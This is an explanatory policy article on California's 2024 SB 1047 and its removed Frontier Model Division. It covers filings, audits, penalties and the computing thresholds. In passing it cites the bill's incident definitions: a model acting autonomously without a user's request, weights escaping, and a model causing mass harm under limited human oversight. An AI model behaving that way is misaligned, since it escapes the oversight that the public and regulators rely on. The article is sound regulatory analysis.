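# California SB 1047's Frontier Model Division: what it would have done and why it was removed

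## What SB 1047 proposed and how the bill changed in 2024

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have created the Frontier Model Division, a state office to oversee the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Developers would have sent the Division their safety filings, and the Division would have written guidance for them and advised the state's lawyers on possible violations. On 15 August 2024, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, announced amendments that removed the Division and moved its main duties to existing bodies. The legislature passed the amended bill at the end of that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

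California drafted SB 1047 twice within seven weeks, once with a dedicated AI office and once without. Comparing the drafts is useful to anyone designing AI oversight because it shows which of a regulator's tasks the bill's supporters thought an existing agency could take over and which they were willing to lose.

### The basic scheme

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a very large model to assess in advance how the model might contribute to a disaster, write down how it would prevent that, and be accountable to the state if it fell short. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis for legislators, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), described the concern as catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

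The duties applied to *covered models*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set two tests for a new model until 2027: its training had to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model also counted if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, and whoever did so became its developer. Fine-tuning below those thresholds produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's safety duties extended to it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, so the bill was aimed at models that companies had yet to release.

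This definition had changed considerably since February. As Wiener introduced it, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had no cost test. It covered a model that used more than 10^26 operations in 2024, a model likely to match such a model's performance on common benchmarks, and a model that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. The $100 million floor was in place by June. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning was added in August, after complaints that startups adapting other companies' models might fall under the bill.

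A *critical harm* was the kind of damage the scheme existed to prevent. In the final text it meant one of the following, where a covered model or a derivative caused it or "materially enabled" it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
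- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Harm from the model combined with other software also did not count if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

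The February text addressed the same harms through the concept of a "hazardous capability". A model had a hazardous capability if it could make such a harm significantly easier to cause, even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. A developer who could reasonably rule this out could make a "positive safety determination", certify it to the Division, and avoid most of the other duties. The exemption was later renamed, and the Assembly's privacy committee removed it in June.

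Before training began, the developer had to adopt a *safety and security protocol*, a written plan for managing these risks over the life of the model. The plan had to set out tests for the risk of critical harm, explain how those tests accounted for later modifications, and state when the developer would carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and every derivative the developer controlled. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Named senior staff were responsible for compliance, and the developer had to review the plan every year.

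Until August, the plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The July text added that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The final text instead tied the plan to a duty to take "reasonable care", a term familiar from ordinary negligence law. Both versions barred the developer from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained.

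SB 1047 gave enforcement to the Attorney General. The Division could advise the Attorney General on enforcement but could not sue or fine anyone. The February text required the Attorney General to sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. A court could order a shutdown or the deletion of a model, and it could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. An injunction or a deletion order required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the penalty required neither. That left room for *pre-harm enforcement*, meaning legal action against a developer for breaking its safety duties before any harm has occurred. The August amendments narrowed pre-harm enforcement.

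### The state bodies involved

The Government Operations Agency (GovOps), one of three parts of California's government that recur in the bill's history, is a cabinet-level agency that handles the state's internal administration, such as purchasing, personnel and technology. Existing law already gave its secretary one AI-related task: developing a plan for standards that would help the state tell genuine images and recordings from deepfakes.

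The February bill would have placed a supervisor of AI developers in the Department of Technology, a part of GovOps that ordinarily deals with the state's own technology. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the department's director is also the state's chief information officer, who advises the governor on the state's computer systems, sets standards for them and tries to cut duplication and cost. The department also approves and oversees state technology projects. None of these duties involves supervising private companies.

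From the start, SB 1047 gave the Attorney General, the state's elected chief law officer and head of the California Department of Justice, the office's usual role of bringing cases on the public's behalf. The August amendments added the job of receiving the compliance statements and incident reports that would otherwise have gone to the Division.

### From introduction to veto

A California bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which review its substance and often amend it. If the bill would cost the state money, it then goes to the Appropriations Committee of the same house. That committee places the costlier bills on its "suspense file" and decides them together at a single hearing, usually without testimony. It can pass a bill, amend it or block it for good.

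A bill that would create a new state office risks failing at this second stage. The Senate Appropriations Committee had already held SB 313, a 2023 bill to establish a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, on its suspense file, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). SB 1047 went onto the suspense file twice, in the Senate on 6 May and in the Assembly on 7 August. The bill still included the Division when it came off the Senate file, but no longer did when it came off the Assembly file.

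The main steps, with the votes in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), were these:

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
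| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

The bill met almost no opposition in the Senate in the spring. Opposition grew over the summer, and the August concessions did not reverse it. Eight more senators voted against the amended bill than in May.

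The privacy committee made the first major changes to the Division at its hearing on 18 June. Its amendments placed the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models (the Board), a small appointed body described in a later section, and gave it more to do. From 2027 the Division would revise the computing thresholds in the definition of a covered model, and from 2028 developers would need a certificate from an outside auditor accredited by the Division. In its analysis, the committee called the whole package "not onerous" and denied that it amounted to a licensing regime.

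The new wording appeared in print on 20 June, and a version with the Assembly Judiciary Committee's changes followed on 3 July. The July text, available as LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), is the last version that contains the Division. By then the bill had moved the Division from the Department of Technology to GovOps, under the direct supervision of the Board, which was independent of the department.

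The Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the Division from the bill on 15 August. Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a tracker entry, lists the removal among several changes that followed talks with industry, including the replacement of criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones and narrower enforcement before harm occurs. Not all the changes favored developers. The same amendments moved up the start of yearly outside audits from 2028 to 2026.

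The committee voted on 15 August to pass the bill "as amended", but no printing bears that date because the amended text came out on 19 August. The Assembly amended the bill again on the floor, which produced a second printing on 22 August. FastDemocracy and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) both list the 19 and 22 August printings, followed by the enrolled version, prepared for the governor, on 3 September.

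The version of the bill printed on 19 August removed the Division. CalMatters' summary of that version shows the deleted words alongside their replacements. The Attorney General would receive filings in the Division's place, and GovOps would write the regulations. The amendments also eliminated the fund that would have held the Division's fees, without replacing it. The second version printed in August did not restore the Division.

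The California State Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, which lists the members on each side by name (*Assembly Journal*, 2024). *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the vote as 49–15. The total is the same, so one member was counted on the wrong side. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg that evening, gave it as 41–9. This was probably an early tally, since 41 votes is the bare majority a bill needs in the 80-seat Assembly.

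The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. In his veto message, quoted by IAPP (an association of privacy professionals), he objected mainly that the bill singled out large systems regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

### Two common errors about the Division

The Board was added to the bill while the Division was still in it, although some accounts treat the Board as the Division's replacement. The privacy committee put the Board above the Division in June, and the July text includes both. When the Division was removed in August, the Board stayed with a different job: GovOps would write the regulations, and they could not take effect until the Board approved them. Anyone who compares only the first and last versions could easily miss this, since the February text has only the Division and the final text has only the Board. A later paper by the Assembly Committee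 on Privacy and Consumer Protection names the Board as the new state agency that SB 1047 would have created, which is correct for the final text but gives no sign that an earlier version had another office beneath the Board.

The other error is the belief that the legislature passed a bill containing the Division and that Newsom's veto stopped it. Wiener and the Assembly Appropriations Committee had dropped the Division more than six weeks before the veto. Digital Policy Alert's *Vetoed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a policy tracker's entry on the veto, nevertheless describes the vetoed bill as one that would have set up a Frontier Model Division under the Department of Technology. A companion entry describes the text the Assembly adopted on 28 August the same way. Both entries are wrong, because the Division was no longer in the bill, and its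 planned location had changed even before it was removed. The tracker most likely carried its description of the February bill forward from one stage to the next. IRIS Merlin, the European Audiovisual Observatory's legal database, correctly places the Division's removal before the two floor votes and the veto.

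## Receiving certifications and incident reports

Under the July text, the Frontier Model Division would have learned about a company's models mainly from documents the company sent it. A developer would have had to send the Division its safety and security protocol before training, a certification of compliance after release and every year afterwards, and a report within 72 hours of any safety incident. The Division could also have asked the operators of large computing clusters for records. The bill gave it no power to inspect a developer's premises or run its own tests on a model, so its oversight would have depended on how candid developers were in their filings and how closely its staff read them.

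The division would have received few filings at first, because no model had yet reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that summarized the July text, expected models to cross it within a year. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted the threshold raised if models of that size became commonplace and harmless, at least "to avoid overwhelming the Frontier Model Division".

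### What developers had to file

The first document the Division would have received was the protocol. A developer had to send a copy before it started training, so the Division would have had the company's plan for testing a model months before the model existed. The July text had no provision for redactions, and the protocol had to describe the tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. After any change to the protocol, however small, the developer had 10 business days to send the new version.

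The bill required a developer to file a certification within 30 days of first making a model available for commercial or public use, and every year after that for as long as the model, or any derivative the developer controlled, remained in use or available. The Division would have chosen the format and the annual date. A developer that had already certified a model would not have had to certify its derivatives separately.

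The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign the annual certification under penalty of perjury. It had to include:

- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or enable, with the result of the developer's own pre-release assessment;
- an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms;
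- an account of how the signing officer had verified compliance, covering the materials the officer reviewed, the tests behind the certification, and contact details for any outsiders the company had relied on;
- from 2028, the latest report from an outside auditor.

The assessment of the protocol's weaknesses would probably have been the most useful part for a regulator, because a senior officer would have had to write down how the company's own plan might fail.

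The July text applied its list of required contents, and its rule about who signs, only to the annual certification and not to the one due after release. A developer could arguably have met the 30-day deadline with a bare sworn declaration and left the details until the next annual date. The final text required the same contents in both certifications.

Business groups objected to the perjury clause. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, listed it among the bill's "excessively harsh penalties" and objected to the certainty that a certification demanded. That complaint concerned the positive safety determination, an exemption that was gone by July, when the developer certified only that it had complied with the bill. Compliance still included not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an officer had to swear to a judgment about risk as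 well as to completed paperwork. An honest mistake about that risk would not have been perjury, however, because in California perjury means willfully stating something one knows to be false.

Incident reports had the shortest deadline, 72 hours. An incident was an event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, even if the harm never happened, in one of four ways: a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested; the theft, leak, misuse or escape of its weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model); a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; or unauthorized use of the model to cause or enable a critical harm. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred, so a company could not wait for its internal investigation to finish. The February text was broader in one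 respect, since it listed similar events without requiring that they increase the risk of a critical harm.

CalChamber also argued in April that the definition of an incident was incompatible with open source, because a developer that let anyone download its model would have to monitor every downstream use. The July text largely avoided this problem by limiting reporting to incidents affecting the covered model itself and derivatives the developer controlled. A copy on someone else's computer counted as a derivative outside the developer's control. As a result, the Division would have heard little from developers about misuse of downloaded models, which developers are least able to stop.

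### Records from computing clusters

The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, are linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest such cluster, running constantly at its theoretical limit, would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

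When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to do what banks call "know your customer" checks. The operator had to record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model. It had to keep the internet addresses the customer connected from, with dates and times, and repeat the checks before each further run of that size. It also had to be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

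Operators had to keep records for seven years and provide them to the Division or the Attorney General on request. It is unclear how much they had to hand over, because the clause covered "appropriate records of actions taken under this section". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this to include the customer's details. But according to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August version of the bill, which used the same phrase, operators had to show what they had done but did not have to hand over the customer records themselves. The narrower reading would be awkward in practice, since a record that an operator checked a customer on a certain date means little without the customer's name.

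These records were valuable because they did not come from the developer. If a company trained a covered model and filed nothing, its cloud provider would still have had a record of the run. Operators would have sent records only on request, so the Division would have needed a reason to ask, such as an employee's complaint. The July text protected staff who reported violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the official who enforces state employment law, and let both officials pass complaints to the Division. The scheme was weakest where a company trained on machines it owned, because no independent operator would have kept records.

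### What the Division could do with the filings

Each year the Division would have had to review the certifications and publish a summary of its findings. It would also have had to publish anonymized incident reports and advise the Attorney General on potential violations. The July text set no deadline for publishing an incident report and did not say what the annual summary should cover. Anonymity might have been hard to preserve because only a handful of companies could afford to train a covered model, so readers might easily have guessed which one had lost control of its weights.

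The Division would have had to revisit its guidance for developers every 24 months in light of the certifications. It would also have had to propose jury instructions on how to judge whether a company's protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of similar companies. Having every company's full protocol on file would have put it in a good position to make that comparison.

A developer decided for itself whether its model posed an unreasonable risk. If it concluded that the model did not, it could release the model and file the certification up to 30 days later. The Division could not reject a certification or delay a release while it asked questions, and developers did not need a license from it. CalChamber had warned in April of an office responsible for "a sweeping array of AI-related regulation". That description fits the Division's powers to write guidance better than its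 handling of filings, because its strongest response to a bad certification was a recommendation to the Attorney General.

A recommendation could still have had expensive consequences. The July text made it unlawful for a developer to break any requirement in the section that contained both the safety duties and the filing duties. For violations from 2026 onwards, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty with a ceiling based on *C*, the cost of the computing power used to train the model at average cloud prices at the time of training:

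- first violation: up to 0.10 × *C*;
- any later violation: up to 0.30 × *C*.

*C* was smaller than the February base, which had included other development costs. As in February, the penalty did not depend on any harm, so a developer faced the same maximum penalty for a late incident report as for a missing safeguard. Cluster operators that failed to do their checks faced the same maximums. Only a court could impose the penalty.

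### The Attorney General as recipient

The August amendments redirected the filings to the Attorney General but kept most of the schedule. The certification under penalty of perjury became a "statement of compliance" with the same signatory and contents, except that the audit report no longer had to accompany it. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says that the amended bill created no new criminal liability and that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would cover false statements.

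The final text extended the duty to file to cover internal use. Under the July version, developers had 30 days to file after offering a model for commercial or public use. Foley & Lardner had pointed out that the bill's release restrictions did not mention private use, which left it unclear how they applied to in-house models. Under the final text, the 30 days began when the developer used the model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A company that used a new model in its own research before selling it would therefore have had to file.

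The amended bill required a developer to publish its protocol prominently before training and send the Attorney General the same version. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could request the unredacted version, which the developer had to keep for as long as the model was available plus five years. The amendments extended the deadline for updates from 10 business days to 30 days and applied it only to material changes. The same rules on publication, redaction and access applied to the yearly audit reports, which were now to begin in 2026.

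Calvin linked these changes to the Division's removal, since publication replaced developers' earlier duty to send it their full protocols and audit reports. The published protocol would have been less detailed than the one the Division was due to receive, because it no longer had to name specific tests and results in advance. Developers would instead have recorded these before release, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and kept the records. Calvin said the requirement changed because testing is iterative and a company may be unable to specify its tests before training begins. The final text gave the Attorney General a right to see the unredacted protocol and audit report on request, but not the test records.

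Under the final text, incident reports were still due within 72 hours, but nobody had to publish them, review the statements of compliance each year or summarize those statements for the public. Calvin said the amendments moved the Division's "three most important responsibilities" to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. That list did not include reading the filings, which suggests that the sponsors thought they could do without that part of the Division's work.

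The amendments also narrowed the penalty, a change the AI company Anthropic had sought. The percentages and the base stayed the same, but the penalty now applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The amendments set separate, much lower penalties for cluster operators of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a $10 million limit for related violations.

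The final text loosened the rules on injunctions by dropping the condition of harm or imminent risk in earlier versions. Calvin noted that the general law already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable". A developer that merely failed to file its statement would probably have faced a court order instead of a fine, and the Attorney General might have struggled to obtain that order.

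### One model under both texts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, spending $150 million on computing. Both figures exceed the thresholds, so the model is covered under either version. Foley & Lardner put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2024, so the example assumes that computing has become somewhat cheaper. Training begins on 2 March 2026, and the developer releases the model publicly on 1 September. The table assumes that SB 1047 is in force and that the developer uses the model only for testing before release.

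| Event | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts, 2 March | Full protocol to the Division beforehand | Redacted protocol published and sent to the Attorney General beforehand |
| Material change to the protocol, 1 June | Full new version to the Division by 15 June | Redacted new version published and sent to the Attorney General by 1 July |
| Public release, 1 September | Certification to the Division by 1 October, under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the Attorney General by 1 October |
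| Developer learns at noon on 10 November that someone has stolen the weights | Report to the Division by noon on 13 November; the Division later publishes an anonymized version | Report to the Attorney General by noon on 13 November |
| Audit for 2026 | None required until 2028 | Redacted report published and sent to the Attorney General |
| Annual filing, 2027 | Certification to the Division, which reviews it and publishes a summary of findings | Statement of compliance to the Attorney General |

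If the developer's staff had started using the model for ordinary work on 1 August, the final text would have required a statement by 31 August, the day before release, while the July text would have required nothing until October.

The maximum penalty for this model is $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one under both versions, but they differ on when a court could impose it. If the developer sent its first certification two months late and nothing bad happened, the July text would let the Attorney General seek up to $15 million, and up to $45 million if the developer were late again the following year. Under the final text, neither delay would carry a civil penalty.

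If thieves got the weights because the developer had skipped the cybersecurity protections the bill required, the ceiling would be $15 million under both versions, assuming a court treats stolen weights as stolen property, which seems likely. If the developer also hid the theft for a month, the July text would treat the failure to report as another violation and expose the developer to the higher ceiling. Under the final text, the Attorney General would have to show that the failure to report itself caused harm or created an imminent threat. That would be harder to prove than a missed deadline, so the concealment might well go unpunished.

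A cloud provider that rented out the computing power for this run without checking its customer would have faced a maximum penalty of $15 million under the July version of the bill and $50,000 under the final text.

### Who would have read the filings

The Division would have existed partly to read these documents, and it would have had to report publicly on them every year. Under the final text, they would have gone to the Attorney General's office, a law enforcement agency with many other responsibilities. The text did not require the office to read them or provide it with AI specialists. Its lawyers would most likely have opened a company's file only after something had gone wrong. An officer's written admission that the protocol might be insufficient could then have been useful evidence, but a specialist who read it in the first year might have noticed the problem in time for the company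 to fix it.

The amendments also directed the filings away from the agency that needed them. The Government Operations Agency would have written safety guidance and updated the computing threshold, taking into account the size of models identified as reasonably likely to cause a critical harm. The best evidence about which models posed that risk would have been in the statements and incident reports. Those would have gone to the Attorney General, and the final text included no procedure for passing them on to the agency.

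In exchange, outside researchers, journalists and rival companies would have been able to read every developer's protocol, which under the July text only the Division was sure to see. They could have compared the protocols and pointed out weak ones. Such comparisons could have mattered in court, because the final text made the quality of a developer's protocol relative to its peers' relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The audit reports would have shown whether each company was following its protocol. The usefulness of these documents would have depended heavily on what was redacted. Calvin expected the audits to prevent improper redactions, which is plausible because auditors had access to unredacted material and checked compliance with the limits on redaction, although the developer would have chosen the auditor.

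The final text did not require the statements of compliance or the incident reports to be published. The public would have seen what companies planned to do and whether auditors thought they were doing it, but it would have lost the official summary of the harms companies considered possible and the anonymized record of incidents. Outsiders might still have obtained some of the statements and incident reports through the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request copies of state documents. The bill exempted only protocols and audit reports from that law, so the Attorney General would have had to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for investigative files, to withhold the other documents. SB 53 later assigned incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

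## Writing guidance, audit rules and the definition of a covered model

Besides reading what developers submitted, the Frontier Model Division would have had the power to issue safety guidance, set terms for the outside auditors who checked developers' compliance, and, from 2027, revise the computing thresholds that determined which models SB 1047 covered. Legislators rewrote all three powers several times between February and August, and eventually gave what remained to GovOps.

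Much of the rewriting concerned how far the Division could bind developers. In California a regulation has the force of law, and an agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and get approval from the state's Office of Administrative Law before the regulation takes effect. Guidance is advice that an agency can publish without those steps, and ordinarily nobody has to follow it.

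| Power | February | Committee draft, June | 3 July | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it | Developers must consider it | GovOps writes it; developers must consider it |
| Audits | Division accredits auditors; developers need not hire one | Accredited auditor compulsory from 2028 | Any outside auditor, compulsory from 2028; Division gives advice on method | Any outside auditor, compulsory from 2026; GovOps writes binding rules by 2027 |
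| Computing thresholds | Fixed in the bill | Division resets them yearly from 2027 | Division resets them yearly from 2027 | GovOps resets them yearly from 2027 |
| Jury instructions | Division proposes them | Division proposes them | Division proposes them | None; similar factors appear in the bill itself |

### Safety guidance

The February text made guidance compulsory. Before training a covered model that did not qualify for the bill's exemption, a developer had to "implement all covered guidance", a phrase that took in far more than the Division's own publications:

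- applicable guidance from the Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards;
- industry best practices, including the precautions of companies with comparable models and any practice that academic or nonprofit experts commonly recognized;
- applicable safety standards from standard-setting organizations.

The bill did not provide for an official list of best practices, so each developer would have had to work out which practices qualified and adopt all of them, even where two conflicted. A precaution that one company took voluntarily could have become compulsory for its rivals once enough people regarded it as best practice.

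Together, several clauses would have let the Division change developers' legal duties by publishing a document. A developer's safety and security protocol had to meet any further criteria that the Division set in guidance, and the Division could add items to the annual certification. A developer also could not rely on an exemption it had claimed wrongly because it overlooked a foreseeable risk, and a risk counted as foreseeable once the Division, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (a new office within NIST) or a developer of a comparable model had identified it. A developer might have challenged the Division's power in court, since California generally bars agencies from enforcing general rules that have not gone through formal rulemaking, and the February text did not exempt the Division from that process.

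In the spring, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a coalition of trade associations objected that nobody could yet tell what would qualify as an industry best practice or which bodies were standard-setters. It asked legislators to wait until the U.S. AI Safety Institute had finished its work. Wiener replied that the definition was deliberately open-ended because the field was changing too fast for a bill to name every guideline or organization that might write one. The committee sympathized with his aim but called the language "arguably overly vague", and he agreed to keep working on it.

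The 16 April version shortened the definition of covered guidance. It dropped standard-setting organizations and the views of academic and nonprofit experts, and limited the rest to material relevant to the safety risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities. Developers still had to implement all the remaining guidance. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee struck out the definition, the duty to implement the guidance and the clause that let the Division add criteria for protocols. It replaced them with a sentence requiring developers to "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organizations. The July text kept that sentence.

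A developer that read the Division's guidance, disagreed with it and did something else would have satisfied this new clause. But if the risk covered by the guidance later materialized, the Attorney General could have asked in court why the company had rejected the published advice. A weak answer would have made it harder for the developer to show the required reasonable assurance (or, after August, reasonable care). Companies often follow nonbinding official advice for that reason.

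The final text required GovOps to issue guidance by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on preventing unreasonable risks of critical harm. The guidance needed the Board's approval. Developers still had to consider it, along with industry best practices and guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, NIST and other reputable bodies. Operators of computing clusters had a similar list. The July text had included the Division's guidance on that list, but the final text did not include GovOps's, so the state no longer had an official role in advising cloud companies on how to check their customers.

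GovOps also had less freedom than the Division in writing guidance, which had to be, "at a minimum", consistent with guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and NIST. This partly met the trade associations' April request, since California would no longer write standards that contradicted the federal ones. It is unclear how tightly the clause would have constrained GovOps. If the federal institute recommended one test and GovOps recommended two, the state guidance would probably have counted as consistent. If the federal institute had advised that a test was unnecessary, GovOps would have had a harder time recommending it. Tying state guidance to a young federal office also carried the risk that the office would change, as it did in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities.

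### Auditors and audits

The February text directed the Division to accredit outside auditors for renewable three-year terms to certify that developers followed the Division's standards, but developers did not have to hire one. The bill only listed audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", among the ways a company could make sure it was following its own protocol.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, thought this was too weak. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, it argued that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It proposed either letting the Division audit developers itself or requiring audits by independent firms that the Division had certified. The committee suggested that Wiener consider government or accredited third-party audits, and added that the Division would need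 more resources. Instead, the next amended version, dated 16 April, described the accreditation process as "optional", and the word was still there in early June.

The Assembly's privacy committee then adopted something close to the institute's second remedy. Its June draft deleted "optional" and required a developer, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available. This rule was much stronger than anything in the earlier versions. The committee insisted that SB 1047 did not create a licensing regime, and no official would have approved a model, but a developer could not have released one without a certificate from a state-approved auditor. The draft also made no provision for delay, so if the Division had accredited nobody by January 2028, a developer would have had no lawful way to release a new covered model.

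That rule lasted about two weeks. The July text struck out both the accreditation scheme and the certificate. From 2028 a developer would instead have to hire an outside auditor every year, and the auditor would write a report covering:

- the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any failures to comply, with recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority.

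An unfavorable audit report would not have stopped a developer from releasing a model. Auditors had to follow "best practices for auditors", and the Division's role was reduced to issuing guidance on what those were. The bill set no deadline for that guidance and no penalty for auditors who ignored it. Because developers chose their own auditors and the state no longer vetted them, a company could have picked a lenient or inexperienced firm without breaking any rule.

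The August amendments gave the state more control over how auditors worked, though they did not restore accreditation. GovOps had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and annually afterwards, setting "binding auditing requirements" to protect the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits. It had to consider existing legal and professional standards and comments from academics, industry, government and the open-source community. Like its safety guidance, the regulations had to be consistent with federal guidance. The amendments also introduced penalties for auditors who intentionally or recklessly violated the audit provisions or GovOps's regulations.

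The penalty clause for auditors appears to contain a numbering error. It singled out auditors who violated paragraph 6 of the audit provisions, which in the final text is the developer's duty to publish a redacted report. The ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation is paragraph 7. The error probably mattered little, because the general clause on intentional violations would still have covered an auditor who lied. The penalty limits are harder to apply, because the $50,000 limit refers to a first violation of the rules for computing clusters and does not mention auditors.

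Timing was a bigger problem, because the final text required developers to hire auditors from 1 January 2026, two years earlier than the July text, but gave GovOps until 1 January 2027 to write the rules. For the first year, auditors would have had only the general instruction to follow best practices. Auditing a company's defenses against mass-casualty misuse of its model was new in 2024 and had no established profession, so the first reports would have been hard to compare with one another. One advantage of starting early was that GovOps could have read the first published reports while it drafted the rules.

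### The computing thresholds

The February text did not let the Division change the definition of a covered model. The definition included an alternative test based on benchmark performance, which avoided the need for updates but left developers unsure whether a smaller, more efficient model counted. The April text would have required the Division to issue guidance by July 2026 on the technical thresholds and benchmarks relevant to deciding whether a model was covered. That guidance could have clarified the statutory definition but not replaced it.

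In June the privacy committee amended the bill to let the Division change the computing thresholds that define a covered model. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Division would have had to issue regulations setting one threshold for training a new model and another for fine-tuning an existing covered model. If it missed the deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force.

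The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained why the 10^26 threshold might prove too high or too low. It thought it possible but unlikely that a model of GPT-4's generation, trained with roughly 10^25 operations, could cause a critical harm. Better training data and architectures might change that, and the committee noted that the European Union had already set a comparable threshold at 10^25. On the other hand, if models trained with 10^27 to 10^29 operations existed five years later, rigorously testing harmless models at 10^26 might make no sense.

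The committee was more worried about fine-tuning. Under the early June version, a fine-tuner became responsible for a model only after using more than 25 percent of the computing that went into the original. The committee's draft replaced this with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 percent of the minimum for a covered model. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible for what other people did to its model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning. As a rough comparison, it cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes), and OpenAI's advice to customers that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens.

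If computing rises in proportion to tokens, 30 percent of GPT-4's training corresponds to about 3.9 trillion tokens, nearly 20 million times the amount that begins to change a model's behavior. The comparison is imperfect because the committee admitted that the leak might not be reliable, and OpenAI's advice concerned ordinary changes, such as a new tone or format, rather than making a safe model dangerous. Still, an outsider could alter a model considerably with a tiny fraction of the computing that would make them responsible for it.

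The new power was weaker than the committee's reasons for it, because the Division could not touch the $100 million cost floor. Let *N* be the number of operations used to train a model, *T* the threshold set by regulation and *p* the average cloud price of one operation. The model was covered only if it passed both tests:

*N* > *T* and *N* × *p* > $100 million

This is the same as requiring *N* to exceed the larger of *T* and $100 million ÷ *p*. Foley & Lardner estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2024, which puts *p* at about one dollar per 10^18 operations and $100 million ÷ *p* at about 10^26, the original threshold. If the Division had concluded that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations were dangerous and lowered *T* to 10^25, those models would still have been outside the bill, because each would have cost only about $50 million to train. Raising *T*, however,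 would have taken effect immediately.

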